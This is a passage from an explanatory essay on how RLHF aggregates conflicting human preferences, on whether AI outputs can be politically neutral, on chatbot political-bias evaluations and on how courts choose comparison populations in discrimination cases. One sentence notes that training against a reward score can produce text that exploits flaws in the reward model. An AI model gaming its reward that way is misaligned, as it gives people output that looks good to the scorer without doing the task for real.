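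A model can also phrase one answer in many ways. Halpern and colleagues warn that the scores can then depend on how many near-copies of each answer are in the data. Ten versions of "green" would give red many more easy wins. They describe a remedy from Procaccia and colleagues, which gives less weight to answers that have many close neighbours. Someone still has to decide when two answers count as close, much as giving groups equal shares requires deciding whether two groups are really one.

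Developers can change the winner even after collecting the data. Halpern and colleagues report that many developers take a majority vote on each pair and discard the margin. With the five people's votes, this method makes blue the winner because it beats both other colours.

Real reward models calculate scores from features of the text, using the same parameters for every answer rather than a separate score for each, and this can override even a unanimous preference. In *Enforcing Axioms for AI Alignment under Loss-Based Rules*, Hollender and Kraiczy (2026) treat principles such as helpfulness and low toxicity as voters, and show that one answer can be both more helpful and less toxic than another and still get a lower score. The fit depends mostly on comparisons that are common or that involve very different answers, so the model can rank two similar answers wrongly even when every voter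 agrees which is better.

More flexible reward models don't necessarily solve this. Hollender and Kraiczy proved that the problem can persist with polynomials of any fixed degree and with some simple neural networks. Changing the data works better, at least in theory. When scores are a weighted sum of features, they agree with unanimous preferences if the feature differences between compared outputs are all the same size and spread evenly across every direction, though they can still contradict a majority.

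Spreading comparisons evenly is itself a choice of distribution. Hollender and Kraiczy ask whether any meaningful standard exists for how often each kind of comparison should appear, and they leave the question open. A developer could instead match the mix of comparisons users would face, which would be closer to a population-proportional target.

### The starting model's habits

Once the scores are fixed, the developer trains the chatbot to earn high ones. Chasing the score alone can produce strange text that exploits flaws in the reward model, so the developer usually adds a penalty for moving away from the starting model. Let π_ref(*y*) be the probability that the starting model gives answer *y*, and let *β* be the strength of the penalty. The best possible result is

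$$\pi(y) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y) \cdot e^{r(y)/\beta}$$

where ∝ means that the probabilities are in proportion to the right-hand side and add up to 1.

Suppose people like two answers equally, but the starting model gives the first 80% of the time and the second 20%. Their scores are equal, so the last factor is the same for both and cancels out. The trained model therefore also splits 80/20, whatever the value of *β*. The table shows how often the trained model gives the second answer in this case and in one where 60% of raters prefer the second answer.

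| Penalty *β* | Raters split 50/50 | 60% prefer the second answer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 27% |
| 0.5 | 20% | 36% |
| 0.1 | 20% | 94% |

With a strong penalty, the trained model mostly gives the answer that most raters like less, but with a weak one it nearly always gives the answer they like more. A penalty of about 0.23 would produce exactly 60%, but a different prompt would need a different value.

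Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) stress in *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* that this happens even if the reward model captures people's preferences perfectly. Avoiding a separate reward model doesn't help either. *From RLHF to Direct Alignment* (2026) notes that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains the chatbot directly on the comparisons, also depends heavily on the starting model.

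Leaving the split at 80/20 is harmless if every rater is indifferent between the two answers. But if half of them love the first answer and half love the second, half the raters would get their favourite only 20% of the time. Halpern and colleagues point out that a single comparison from each rater would look the same in both cases.

Xiao and colleagues propose replacing the penalty with a reward for variety, which they call preference matching. The chatbot then gives each answer with probability proportional to *e* raised to the answer's score, so a 60/40 preference between two answers produces a 60/40 split in how often it gives them. In tests on two fairly small models, this reduced the gap between the chatbot's answers and the reward model's preferences by 29% and 41%.

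The simplest version made one of the models produce mostly meaningless text, so the matching was applied only to text to which the starting model assigned a high enough probability. The starting model therefore still affects which answers are eligible.

Matching the scores can also produce a different distribution from that of people's favourites. With the scores from the colour example, preference matching would give red 51% of the time, blue 38% and green 11%. Among the five people, 40% have red as their favourite, 60% have blue and nobody has green.

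### Giving each favourite its share

Kim, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond RLHF and NLHF*, start from a near-tie between two answers. If 50.1% of people prefer one answer, a system that simply maximises the score gives it every time, so almost half the population never gets the answer they prefer. A drop in support to 49.9% is enough to make the system switch entirely to the other answer.

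They want each answer to appear roughly as often as people rank it first, and they set four requirements, or axioms:

- Monotonicity means that an answer's probability doesn't fall when someone moves it up their ranking.
- Pareto efficiency means that if everyone prefers one answer to another, the less popular one doesn't get the higher probability.
- Population-proportional alignment means that every answer gets at least some fraction *α* of the share of people who rank it first. If *α* is 0.5, an answer that 20% of people rank first must appear at least 10% of the time.
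- Population-bounded manipulability limits how far a group can boost its favourite by misreporting its other preferences. The limit depends on the group's size, and only a group containing everyone can secure its favourite every time.

One simple rule satisfies all four. Pick a person at random and give their favourite answer. Theorists call it random dictatorship, although nobody has more power than anyone else. Unfortunately, no system can learn to follow it from pairwise comparisons alone, because two populations can make identical comparisons and have different favourites:

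| | Rankings | Favourites |
|---|---|---|
| First population | One third each: A, B, C; B, A, C; C, A, B | A 33%, B 33%, C 33% |
| Second population | Two thirds: A, B, C; one third: C, B, A | A 67%, B 0%, C 33% |

In both populations, two thirds of people prefer A to B, two thirds prefer A to C, and two thirds prefer B to C. More comparisons of this kind would not reveal whether B is anyone's favourite.

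Kim and colleagues therefore work with upper limits on the share of people who favour each answer. Everyone whose favourite is A prefers A to each of the others, so their share can't exceed A's lowest win rate. The limits here are 67% for A and 33% each for B and C. Setting each answer's probability in proportion to its limit gives A 50%, B 25% and C 25%. In either population, every answer gets at least three quarters of its proportional share, although B appears a quarter of the time even in a population where it is nobody's favourite.

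With the five people and three colours, the method gives 40% red, 60% blue and no green. It can do much worse when there are many options. Kim and colleagues proved that with 20 options, no method that uses only pairwise comparisons can guarantee every option more than a tenth of its proportional share in every population.

This limit comes from what developers ask people, and they could ask more. Halpern and colleagues describe results showing that, under suitable assumptions, asking each person to make two comparisons, or to choose the best of three answers, can reveal much more about the mix of preferences.

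Kim and colleagues tested their method on 1,297 people's rankings of 20 films. The win rate is how often people would prefer the system's choice to a film picked at random. The last column shows the probability of choosing the film whose fans did worst, as a percentage of that film's proportional share.

| Method | Win rate | Worst-served group |
|---|---|---|
| Standard RLHF | 77.8% | 0% |
| Nash learning | 77.1% | 0% |
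| Kim and colleagues' method, most proportional setting | 59.9% | 48.7% |

Nash learning is a majority-based alternative to RLHF. Proportional treatment has a major drawback here, since it often recommends films that most people don't want. The developer can use a setting to move gradually between the first and last rows.

The results for language models are weaker. The worst-served groups did better than under DPO, but none of the results was close to proportional. In one test, the researchers trained a version of Qwen2.5-3B to name a favourite colour, using 1,000 simulated people and ten colours. The worst-served group got 8.8% of its proportional share, compared with essentially nothing under DPO, but the win rate against the original model fell from 85.7% to 61.6%. In another test, 80% of simulated users liked friendly answers and 20% liked unfriendly ones. The worst-served group got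 50% of its proportional share, compared with 38% under DPO, and the win rates were almost the same.

### Maximal lotteries

Maura-Rivero and colleagues think the near-tie is less of a problem than the defeat of blue. They recommend maximal lotteries, which draw an answer at random from a specially chosen distribution. On average, at least as many people will prefer that answer as will prefer one drawn from any other distribution.

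If one answer beats every other by a majority, the maximal lottery always gives that answer. It mixes answers when majority preferences form a cycle. Suppose Ana ranks red, blue, green; Bob ranks green, red, blue; and Carla ranks blue, green, red. Two of the three prefer red to blue, two prefer blue to green, and two prefer green to red. The lottery then gives each colour a third of the time.

Developers can approximate this with Nash learning, which trains a model to give answers that people prefer to those of any rival model. In the experiments with Gemma 2 2b, a model trained with one such method answered blue where a model trained with standard RLHF answered red, and it still answered blue when green was removed. With the circular preferences, it gave each colour about a third of the time, while the standard RLHF model settled on green, even though green had no more support than the other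 colours.

The same five people's comparisons can therefore produce very different outputs:

| Method | Red | Blue | Green |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always give the highest Bradley–Terry score | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Preference matching | 51% | 38% | 11% |
| Kim and colleagues' method | 40% | 60% | 0% |
| Maximal lottery | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Maximal lotteries also have an advantage when comparisons don't show how strongly people feel. Halpern and colleagues describe a proof about a method's worst case, which is how far it falls short of the answer that would satisfy people most on average when their hidden feelings are least favorable to the method. When raters nearly always pick the answer they like more, no method based on one comparison per person has a noticeably better worst case than the maximal lottery. Always giving the answer with the highest Bradley–Terry score has a worst case at least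 about twice as bad.

### One answer or proportional shares

No method can always give the majority's choice and also sometimes give the minority's. If 60% of people prefer blue to red, a maximal lottery never gives red, while a proportional method gives red 40% of the time.

Always giving the majority's choice satisfies more people on average than mixing answers in proportion to preferences, just as always guessing "man" is the most accurate way to guess the gender of American chief executives. If 60% of users prefer blue and 40% prefer another colour, always answering blue gives 60% of users the colour they prefer, compared with 52% for a 60/40 mix. May's theorem also supports majority rule between two options, deriving it from a few conditions such as treating all voters alike.

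One answer should clearly win when the disagreement is about quality or about a fact, such as whether a vaccine is safe. RLHF's usual assumption, that disagreement is mostly error around a shared standard, is reasonable in these cases. One answer should also win when people must decide together, since a city can't compromise by closing a street to 60% of its cars.

Proportional shares are easier to justify when tastes differ, the system answers many times, and no single output matters much. For example, if 40% of people like Welsh-sounding names for a fictional village, a model that never produces one serves them badly, and the majority loses little by seeing some. Hollender and Kraiczy also question whether scores should always follow the majority, because the result would then jump from one position to the other when support passes 50%. They suggest that in many uses people may prefer something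 in between.

A personal assistant, though, can often do better than either option. If users' preferred colours are on record, or users can supply them, it can satisfy nearly everyone, compared with 60% or 52%. Answering at random makes sense mainly when the system can't distinguish between users. However, personalisation still risks creating echo chambers on matters of opinion.

### Actual and idealised preferences

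All these methods take people's choices as given, but people often choose differently when they know more. Suppose 65 of 100 raters prefer a confident answer about treating a burn to a more cautious one. Once the raters learn that the confident answer recommends something harmful, 95 choose the cautious one. Few people would say the chatbot should follow the first vote.

In *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment* (2020), the philosopher Iason Gabriel distinguished several things an AI system might be aligned with. It might follow a person's instructions, the preferences their behaviour reveals, or the preferences they would have if they were informed and reasoned well. It might also aim at their well-being or at moral values. Gabriel argued that preferences alone are not enough, partly because people can want things that harm themselves or others. He favoured looking for fair principles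 that people with different moral beliefs could accept.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the risks of AI, took idealisation much further in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition* (2004). He proposed that an AI far more capable than humans should act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and were closer to the people they wish they were. It would act only where people's improved wishes agree.

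Idealised preferences are attractive because people would want their mistakes corrected. The main difficulty is that nobody can observe these preferences, just as nobody can observe a world corrected for injustice. A developer can show raters evidence and ask again, which works well in the burn example. On immigration, the result may depend on which facts the developer shows, in what order and for how long. Two careful procedures could produce different "informed" majorities, and a developer could choose the procedure whose result it liked. Actual choices are often less wise than idealised ones, but outsiders can check them.

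People might also still disagree after learning everything relevant. If informed people split 60/40 on immigration, the developer faces the same choice between always giving one answer and giving each answer in proportion to its support. Yudkowsky's proposal avoids the problem by not acting where people's wishes conflict, but a chatbot has to reply, even if it only sets out both sides or declines to take a side.

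## Whether any reference distribution can be neutral

People mean different things when they call an AI system neutral. A chatbot may seem neutral because it sets out both sides of a dispute, while an image generator may seem neutral because it copies official statistics or because it gives every group the same share.

### Four senses of neutral

Suppose a town owns a hall, and two campaigns, one rich and one poor, want to hold meetings there before a vote. The town could be neutral in at least four senses:

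- It is neutral in intention if officials don't choose their policy to help either campaign.
- It is neutral in procedure if it applies the same rule to both, such as a fee of $500 a night.
- It is neutral in effect if its policy doesn't improve either campaign's chances relative to the other's.
- It is neutral by leaving things as they are if it keeps the hall closed and the campaigns make do with what they have.

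Suppose a town rents its hall to two political campaigns, one rich and one poor. Charging both the same fee is neutral in procedure, but the poor campaign may be unable to pay it. Closing the hall to both does not hurt the rich campaign if it already has a theatre. A discount for the poor campaign would make their chances more equal, but it would no longer treat both campaigns by the same rule. Whether a policy is neutral in effect also depends on what it is compared with. Closing the hall changes neither campaign's chances compared with a town that has no hall, but it leaves the rich campaign ahead compared with equal chances.

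The philosopher John Rawls distinguished several of these senses in *Political Liberalism* (1993). *Political Neutrality in AI Is Impossible* (Fisher, Appel and colleagues, 2025) quotes one of his definitions, that the state must do nothing intended to favour one comprehensive doctrine, meaning a general view of what is right and how to live, such as a religion, over another. Rawls called this neutrality of aim and thought a just state could achieve it. He considered neutrality of effect impracticable, because any constitution makes some ways of life easier to maintain than others. For example, a sect that depends on isolating its children will probably lose members wherever children can read what they like, even if nobody designed the schools to weaken it.

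Harvard Magazine's *Cass Sunstein on the constitution in the 21st century* (2014) describes an example from Sunstein, an American legal scholar. A cafeteria has to put some snack at the front of the line, and that snack will become more popular. Similarly, an image generator asked for "a doctor" has to show somebody.

None of the candidate targets is neutral in all four senses:

| Target | Intention | Procedure | Effect | Leaving things as they are |
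|---|---|---|---|---|
| World as it is | Can be neutral | Treats current job holders alike | Closest to neutral, if the comparison is with the present trend | Keeps the workforce's shares but usually changes the model's |
| Equal shares | Can be neutral | Treats categories alike | Makes small groups more visible | Changes both |
| Resident population | Can be neutral | Treats residents alike | Makes groups that hold few of the jobs more visible | Changes both, but keeps the population's shares |
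| Corrected world | Disputed, because it aims to undo some groups' advantages | Treats groups alike once people agree which causes are unjust | Makes groups that lost out through injustice more visible | Changes both |

The "effect" entry for the world as it is follows from the simple model of pictures and careers, in which pictures that match the workforce neither speed up nor slow down changes in women's share of a job. But if discrimination is part of the present trend, such pictures also leave the effects of discrimination unchanged.

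The last column is ambiguous because it could mean matching society as it is or leaving the model as it is. In the CEO test by Zheng and colleagues, a developer couldn't have done both, because none of the models came close to the workforce's share of women.

### Sunstein on the status quo

"Status quo neutrality" is Sunstein's term. Sunstein (1993), in *The Partial Constitution*, argued that American constitutional law treats existing arrangements as neutral and just, and any departure from them as partisan. By the status quo he meant what people and groups now have, including their property, income, legal rights and even preferences. His argument has three main steps:

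1. Markets depend on law. Nobody could own a factory or enforce an employment contract without rules that the state makes and upholds.
2. The existing distribution of wealth is therefore partly the state's work, and a government that leaves it alone is continuing a policy.
3. That policy needs a justification just as a new one would. The status quo may turn out to be justified, but only by the reasons in its favour.

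Sunstein's best-known example is *Lochner v. New York*, a 1905 case in which the Supreme Court struck down a limit on bakers' working hours. In his 1987 article *Lochner's Legacy*, he said the Court's main error was to treat the market as part of nature. The judges could then regard long hours as the neutral starting point and the limit as interference, although government had also created the law of contract.

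According to West's *The Constitution of Reasons* (1994), Sunstein did want government to be neutral, in the sense that it should back every law with reasons that appeal to the interest of the community rather than to the interest or power of one faction.

The argument fits AI developers less well than governments, because a company that makes an image generator didn't create the labour market. But the company does choose which figures to copy, and the argument's third step applies to that choice. The current makeup of chief executives isn't in itself a reason to copy it, though an economist simulating the workforce can give one.

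Historians of the Court have challenged Sunstein's account of *Lochner*. Bernstein (2003), in *Lochner's Legacy's Legacy*, denies that the judges of the period saw the common law (judge-made rules on property and contract) as natural, or that they set out to protect the existing distribution of wealth. He also denies that the Court later changed course because it recognised a mistake about baselines. Sunstein (2003), in *Reply*, conceded that his article "was not a work of legal history" but maintained that the Court had used common-law baselines to question legislation. Even if Bernstein is right about the judges, Sunstein's general argument could still hold, because whether a baseline needs a justification doesn't depend on what the judges believed in 1905.

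Bennett's objections in *Of Gnarled Pegs and Round Holes* are more damaging. He complains that Sunstein never specifies what counts as a good enough reason, and that Sunstein uses "status quo" sometimes to mean holdings of property and sometimes just a widely held belief that he rejects. Bennett also argues that Sunstein himself relies on the status quo. For example, Sunstein supports extensive regulation of broadcasters but only mild regulation of newspapers, which is roughly how American law already treated them.

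Sunstein also defends private property because it lets people plan and protects their independence from the state. This defence is consistent with his theory because he gives reasons for it. But Bennett points out that the starting point would stop mattering only if reason, without habit or precedent, gave a unique answer to every question. When the reasons on each side are about equally good, people often keep what they have because change takes effort and upsets plans. That tie-breaker is sensible for property but much weaker for the gender of invented chief executives, since hardly anyone has made plans that depend on it.

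### May's theorem

Sometimes treating everyone alike is enough to determine a rule. In 1952 the mathematician Kenneth May proved that in a vote between two options, majority rule is the only rule that meets four conditions:

- The rule gives a result, either a winner or a tie, for every possible set of votes.
- Swapping two people's votes never changes the result. This is called anonymity.
- If everyone switches sides, the result switches too. This is called neutrality.
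- If an option is tied or winning and someone changes their vote in its favour, it wins. This is called positive responsiveness.

To see why, let *x* be the number of votes for A and *y* the number for B, with everyone else abstaining. Anonymity means only these two numbers matter. If *x* = *y* and everyone switches sides, the numbers stay the same, so the result must equal its own reverse, which is true only of a tie. If someone who abstained then votes for A, positive responsiveness makes A the winner, and A keeps winning as it gains more votes. The same reasoning applies to B, so whichever option has more votes wins.

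The neutrality condition rules out favoring the status quo. Under a rule that requires two thirds of the votes for any change, the old policy stays in place even when 60% of voters support a new one.

The theorem applies only after someone has decided who the voters are. In the example about closing streets to cars, 55% of residents were in favour, but only 43% of everyone affected was. Majority rule treats all voters alike in both groups, yet it approves the closure if only residents vote and rejects it if everyone affected votes.

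It also needs exactly two options. Ana, Bob and Carla's preferences formed a cycle, so every colour lost to another by two votes to one. Any argument for choosing red applies equally to the other colours, so a rule that treats all people equally and all colours equally must declare a three-way tie. In other cases, several such rules pick different winners. With the five people in the colour example, the Borda count chose red, but blue was the majority's favourite.

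Even with two options and a fixed electorate, May's theorem doesn't determine how often a chatbot should give each answer. Random dictatorship, which picks the favourite of a randomly chosen voter, also treats all voters equally and both options equally. May's framework excludes this method because every outcome must be a definite winner or a tie.

Symmetry can fix a target distribution, but the developer still has to decide whether to treat categories or people alike. Treating categories alike gives each category an equal share, while treating people alike gives each category its share of the population.

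### Whether neutrality is impossible

Fisher and colleagues define political neutrality as not favouring some political viewpoints over others, and argue that no AI system can achieve it. One of their arguments is that the idea of neutrality depends on values such as tolerance and civility. This shows that a neutral chatbot can't be neutral about tolerance, but it could still be neutral between two parties that both accept tolerance. Fisher and colleagues allow that some forms of neutrality may be possible for people who accept such values.

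They also argue that the political spectrum has no neutral point, because a moderate view is a position too. This is a good objection to a chatbot that always recommends a compromise. It is a weaker objection to one that describes the left-wing, moderate and right-wing positions without recommending any, though someone still has to choose which positions to include.

They say doing nothing isn't neutral, because it favours the stronger side. If the town keeps its hall closed, the rich campaign does keep its advantage. Whether this favours the rich campaign depends on whether we compare the result with equal chances or with what would have happened if the town had no hall.

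Two further arguments raise serious practical problems for neutrality but don't show that it is impossible in principle. The first is that nobody can be sure of a policy's consequences or a developer's true intentions, so nobody can confirm that a system is neutral in effect or intention. The system could still be neutral, just as a coin can be fair even though we can't prove it. The second is that training data and human raters bring in biases, and that even a model that is neutral on average can give a one-sided answer on a particular occasion, as a fair coin lands on one side in any single toss.

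Taken together, the arguments show that no system can be neutral relative to every baseline at once. For distributions, this is easy to prove. If *p*₁ and *p*₂ are two reference distributions and *q* is the distribution of outputs, then

$$TV(q, p_1) + TV(q, p_2) \ge TV(p_1, p_2)$$

Women are 33% of current chief executives and would be 50% under equal shares, so the two references are 17 percentage points apart. A model can match either one exactly, but its output's distances from the two must add up to at least 17 points. If 41.5% of the chief executives in its output were women, it would be 8.5 points from each.

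Fisher and colleagues borrow an idea from the philosopher Joseph Raz, who wrote in 1986 that neutrality "can be a matter of degree". A system that can't be fully neutral could still be closer to neutral than another. Judging which system is closer usually requires a baseline too, but some comparisons come out the same for several baselines. If one model makes 60% of its chief executives women and another makes 90%, the first is closer to the workforce, the resident population and equal shares.

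### Eight approximations

Fisher and colleagues propose eight ways to approximate political neutrality. The first four apply to a single answer, the next three to a whole system, and the last to all the systems people use.

| Approximation | What happens | Main costs |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model declines to answer | Frustrates users and can withhold important facts, such as a minority's legal rights |
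| Avoidance | The model says something related without answering | Confuses users, and the fact it mentions may look like an endorsement |
| Reasonable pluralism | The model presents all reasonable views | Someone must decide what is reasonable; answers get long, and weak views can look as credible as strong ones |
| Output transparency | The model labels a one-sided answer as one-sided | The answer can still influence people |
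| Uniform neutrality | The model treats all users and similar topics alike | Rules out personal advice, and every user may get the same slanted answer |
| Reflective neutrality | The model mirrors each user's own views | Reinforces what users already believe |
| System transparency | The developer publishes the system's known biases | Users may be influenced even when they know about the biases |
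| Neutrality through diversity | People can choose among systems with different slants | Users get contradictory answers, and some of the systems may be unsafe |

A chatbot that avoids taking a position can reintroduce status quo neutrality. If someone asks how much of a budget should go to schools and the chatbot replies that the current figure is 30%, the reply is accurate, but some readers will take 30% as the recommendation.

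Uniform and reflective neutrality are hard to combine on the same question, because uniform neutrality requires ignoring who the user is and reflective neutrality requires following the user's views. They are neutral relative to different baselines, so the eight methods can't all be steps towards the same ideal.

The researchers also tested several models on 3,000 prompts asking for political opinions. OpenAI's GPT-4o presented several viewpoints 99.3% of the time, while R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, took a side without saying so in about 21% of its answers. GPT-4o's high score deserves some caution because it also labelled all the answers, and a human check of those labels found only 75% agreement.

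The researchers had to decide which questions were open to debate. They wanted direct answers about rights in the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so they faulted Claude 3.5 Sonnet for presenting several viewpoints on 68.8% of those questions. But the Declaration includes a right to paid holidays, and someone who thinks that right is debatable would prefer Claude's approach.

### Measuring political slant

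Researchers who measure a chatbot's political slant also need a baseline, and their results can differ because their baselines do.

One approach uses current public opinion as the baseline, as Santurkar and colleagues did when they compared models' opinions with American surveys. A related approach uses the positions of political parties or candidates. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) describes a study of six models before Sweden's election. The models carried out 77 kinds of writing task on 107 issues, producing about 148,000 texts. The researchers classified each text as positive, negative or neutral about a proposal and compared the results with the parties' positions. Most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics, while xAI's Grok deviated on migration, crime and gender. The Swedish middle may be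 well to the left of the American one, so the same texts could count as slanted in the United States.

*Researchers* (University of Copenhagen, 2026) describes a Danish study that asked models to take positions on statements from quizzes that help voters compare candidates. Brookings' *Is the politicization of generative AI inevitable?* also used quizzes, to place seven chatbots on a partisan scale. The centre of such a scale depends on which statements the quiz's designers included.

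Another approach asks users whether an answer seems slanted. Researchers at Dartmouth and Stanford showed answers from older models to a representative sample of 10,000 Americans. People preferred neutral answers even to answers that matched their own party's position. The baseline here is the raters' sense of where the centre is, so it depends on who the raters are. Suppose 30% of Democrats and 70% of Republicans think an answer leans left. In a panel split equally between the parties, 50% would say it leans left, but in a panel of 80% Democrats and 20% Republicans, 38% would.

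Mirrored prompts avoid the need to locate a centre. Anthropic's test pairs a request from a left-leaning perspective with a similar one from the right, and another model compares the two answers. According to Fortune (2025), the aim is to treat competing views "with equal depth, engagement, and quality of analysis". The test has 1,350 paired prompts on 150 topics, according to Stephen's Lighthouse's *Anthropic releases open-source political-bias eval with 1,350 tests*. Briefly's *Anthropic's bot bias test shows Grok and Gemini are more "evenhanded"* reports even-handedness scores of 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, about 95% for two Claude models, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4.

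Axios' *Anthropic tries to measure bot bias* (2025) reports that Anthropic acknowledged that people have not agreed on what political bias is or how to measure it. Even with even-handedness as the baseline, applying it takes judgment. Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* reports that when GPT-5 graded a sample of 250 prompts, it sometimes accepted a pair of answers as even-handed although one was polite but didn't do what the user had asked.

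The choice of pairs also matters. Essays for and against open borders have a different midpoint from essays for slightly raising and slightly lowering immigration. And equal treatment is the wrong standard if one side is false, as with essays on whether vaccines cause autism.

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) uses the company's own standard of objectivity. The test has about 500 questions, five for each of 100 topics, ranging from emotionally charged liberal wording to emotionally charged conservative wording. GPT-5 thinking scores each answer from 0 to 1, looking for five faults:

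- dismissing the user's viewpoint
- amplifying the user's political stance
- presenting political opinions as the model's own
- covering one side more than another
- refusing to discuss a political question without a good reason

Among older models, o3 had a worst-case bias score of 0.138 and GPT-4o had one of 0.107. OpenAI reports that the GPT-5 models' bias scores are about 30% lower than those of earlier models. Even the reference answers OpenAI wrote to illustrate its standard didn't score zero. Strongly worded liberal prompts pulled the models away from objectivity more than strongly worded conservative prompts did.

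OpenAI also estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all ChatGPT responses show signs of political bias. Most conversations aren't about politics, so the rate among political responses could be much higher. If 1% of responses were political, 0.01% of all responses would be 1% of the political ones.

The *Washington Post* got a very different result in June 2026. Schaul (2026), in *Are ChatGPT and other AI chatbots politically biased?*, used the Dartmouth and Stanford questions, more than two dozen in all, and asked each model to answer in at most 30 words. A reporter then marked whether each answer contained a left-leaning position, a right-leaning one or both. The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions* lists the results:

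| Model | Answers with only left-leaning positions |
|---|---|
| OpenAI GPT-5.5 | 80% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 70% |
| Gab Arya | 50% |
| Anthropic Claude Opus 4.8 | 43% |
| xAI Grok 4.3 | 40% |
| Google Gemini 3.1 Pro | 7% |

Arya's position is surprising because Gab, a right-wing social media site, says it built the model on conservative principles. Gemini gave both sides in 93% of its answers.

The *Post* repeated each question five times and found that the shares stayed fairly stable. OpenAI said it could not replicate the findings. Anthropic objected that the test doesn't reflect normal use, since Claude usually has more room for context. That objection is reasonable given the 30-word limit, although Gemini fit both sides within it.

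This test's baseline is that each answer should contain both a left-wing and a right-wing American position. By that standard, Gemini did well even when it argued for and against using the US military to conquer territory for its resources. The other models did not argue for conquest, and many people would think they were right. Schaul also notes that two models argued against the death penalty although most Americans support it, which adds public opinion as another baseline.

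OpenAI's figure of under 0.01% and the *Post*'s 80% are compatible because they concern different models, and OpenAI's figure covers all conversations while the *Post* asked only about politics. A model could also pass Anthropic's test, which uses mirrored prompts, and fail the *Post*'s. For example, it might write equally good essays for and against a wealth tax on request but support the tax whenever asked a plain question about it.

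### A modest kind of neutrality

A more modest claim of neutrality requires the developer to choose a rule that people could accept without knowing whom it would favour, publish it, and apply it to all sides alike. The resulting distribution may still favour some people over others.

When two football teams toss a coin to choose ends, for example, one of them may have to play into the sun. The result helps the other team, but both can accept the toss beforehand because neither knows who will win it, and they don't have to agree on who deserves the better end.

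This standard still rules out much. Suppose a developer uses equal shares for chief executives, which gives women 50%, and workforce shares for nurses, which gives women almost 90%. Each choice is defensible on its own. But if the developer picks whichever target gives women the larger share in each job, the real rule is to favour women, and a man who saw that rule written down would have good reason to object. A chatbot that writes campaign speeches for one party but refuses to write them for the other also fails the standard, wherever the political centre is.

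Sunstein's objection still has some force, because applying one rule to groups that start from unequal positions can preserve the inequality. A general rule can allow for this, for example by giving extra weight for 20 years to any group that the law once barred from a profession. Someone who didn't know which group they belonged to could accept that rule, although people would still argue about the weight and the number of years.

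The standard also leaves some people out. A person who thinks only the true religion deserves a hearing won't accept a rule that treats religions alike, whether or not they know which religion the rule favours.

Several rules can also pass the test. People who didn't know which group they belonged to might choose population shares because everyone would count equally, or a guaranteed minimum in case they turned out to be in a very small group. Experiments can show which rule people choose under such conditions, but developers could still reasonably adopt different rules. If a developer publishes its rule, users can at least check whether the developer follows it.

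## How law and government pick the comparison population

American courts had to choose between reference distributions long before the question arose for chatbots. When the government accuses an employer of discrimination because few of its workers come from some group, the court has to decide which population to compare the workforce with.

### Hazelwood's teachers

Hazelwood is a suburban school district in St. Louis County, Missouri. In 1973 the federal government sued it for discriminating against Black teachers. Title VII, the main American law against job discrimination, had covered public employers only since March 1972. Over the next two school years the district hired 405 teachers, of whom 15 (3.7%) were Black. The U.S. Supreme Court, in *Hazelwood School District v. United States* (1977), considered three groups that the district's teachers might be compared with:

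| Comparison group | Black share | Expected Black hires out of 405 | Actual hires (15) compared with expected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Teachers in the county and the city of St. Louis | 15.4% | 62 | 6.5 standard deviations below |
| Teachers in the county alone | 5.7% | 23 | 1.7 standard deviations below |
| Hazelwood's pupils | 2.3% | 9 | 1.9 standard deviations above |

The last column shows how surprising 15 would be if the district had picked its teachers at random from a population with that Black share. With *n* hires and a share of *p*, the expected number is *np*, and a standard deviation, the typical size of a chance fluctuation, is

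$$\sqrt{np(1-p)}$$

For a share of 15.4%, the standard deviation is about 7 teachers, so a shortfall of 47 is far too large to be luck. The Court regarded a gap of more than two or three standard deviations as a reason to suspect that race had played a part in hiring.

The trial judge had compared teachers with pupils and seen nothing suspicious. The Supreme Court rejected that comparison and held that the right group was qualified teachers in the local labour market. It had earlier accepted the general population as the comparison for jobs that many people can learn, such as driving a truck. The dispute then turned to where the local labour market ended.

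The government wanted to include the city because Hazelwood recruited there. About a third of the teachers Hazelwood hired in one year lived in the city. The district wanted to exclude the city because the city's schools were trying to keep their staff 50% Black. That policy raised the Black share of the area's teachers and might have drawn away people who would otherwise have applied to Hazelwood.

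The Court sent the case back to the trial court without choosing a benchmark, along with five questions, including how many Black city teachers would rather work somewhere like Hazelwood and what the racial makeup of the city's staff would have been without its hiring policy. Answering the second requires a counterfactual distribution, much like a corrected-world target, except that it removes a hiring policy rather than an injustice. The Court also acknowledged that the right figure might lie between 5.7% and 15.4%. By the Court's method, the shortfall passes two standard deviations at a benchmark of just over 6% and three at about 8%. The trial court therefore needed to know only whether the right figure was close to the bottom of the range.

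The choice of benchmark mattered much less for the district's whole staff. In 1973, 22 of its 1,231 teachers were Black, when even the 5.7% benchmark would give about 70. But many of those teachers were hired before Title VII applied to the district, so the Court wanted to look at new hires separately.

Justice John Paul Stevens, the only dissenter, thought the government had already proved its case. He estimated that fair hiring would have produced 30 or 40 Black teachers, and pointed out that the district was eight short even by its own preferred benchmark. Justice Byron White joined the majority but, in an opinion printed with *Dothard v. Rawlinson* (White, 1977), regretted that it had relatively neglected the people who actually applied. Applicants are the natural comparison for judging how an employer treats the people who come to it. But nobody had clear figures on the race of Hazelwood's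 applicants, and applicants can also be a misleading group because recruiting affects who applies. When the district sent recruiters to colleges in the 1960s, it made no serious effort at Missouri's two mainly Black ones.

The Court used the labour market figures as evidence of how the district made its hiring decisions, not as targets, and repeated that Title VII "imposes no requirement that a work force mirror the general population". It reasoned that fair hiring should produce a roughly representative staff over time unless there is some other explanation, and an employer can rebut the inference of discrimination by providing one. If a developer adopts 15.4% as a target for invented teachers, there is no comparable inference to rebut, because no hiring took place and the figure can't be evidence of how it was done.

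### The four-fifths rule

The government accused Hazelwood of deliberate discrimination. American law also recognises disparate impact, which occurs when a practice that treats everyone alike on paper, such as a height requirement for a desk job, excludes one group more than another without a good enough reason.

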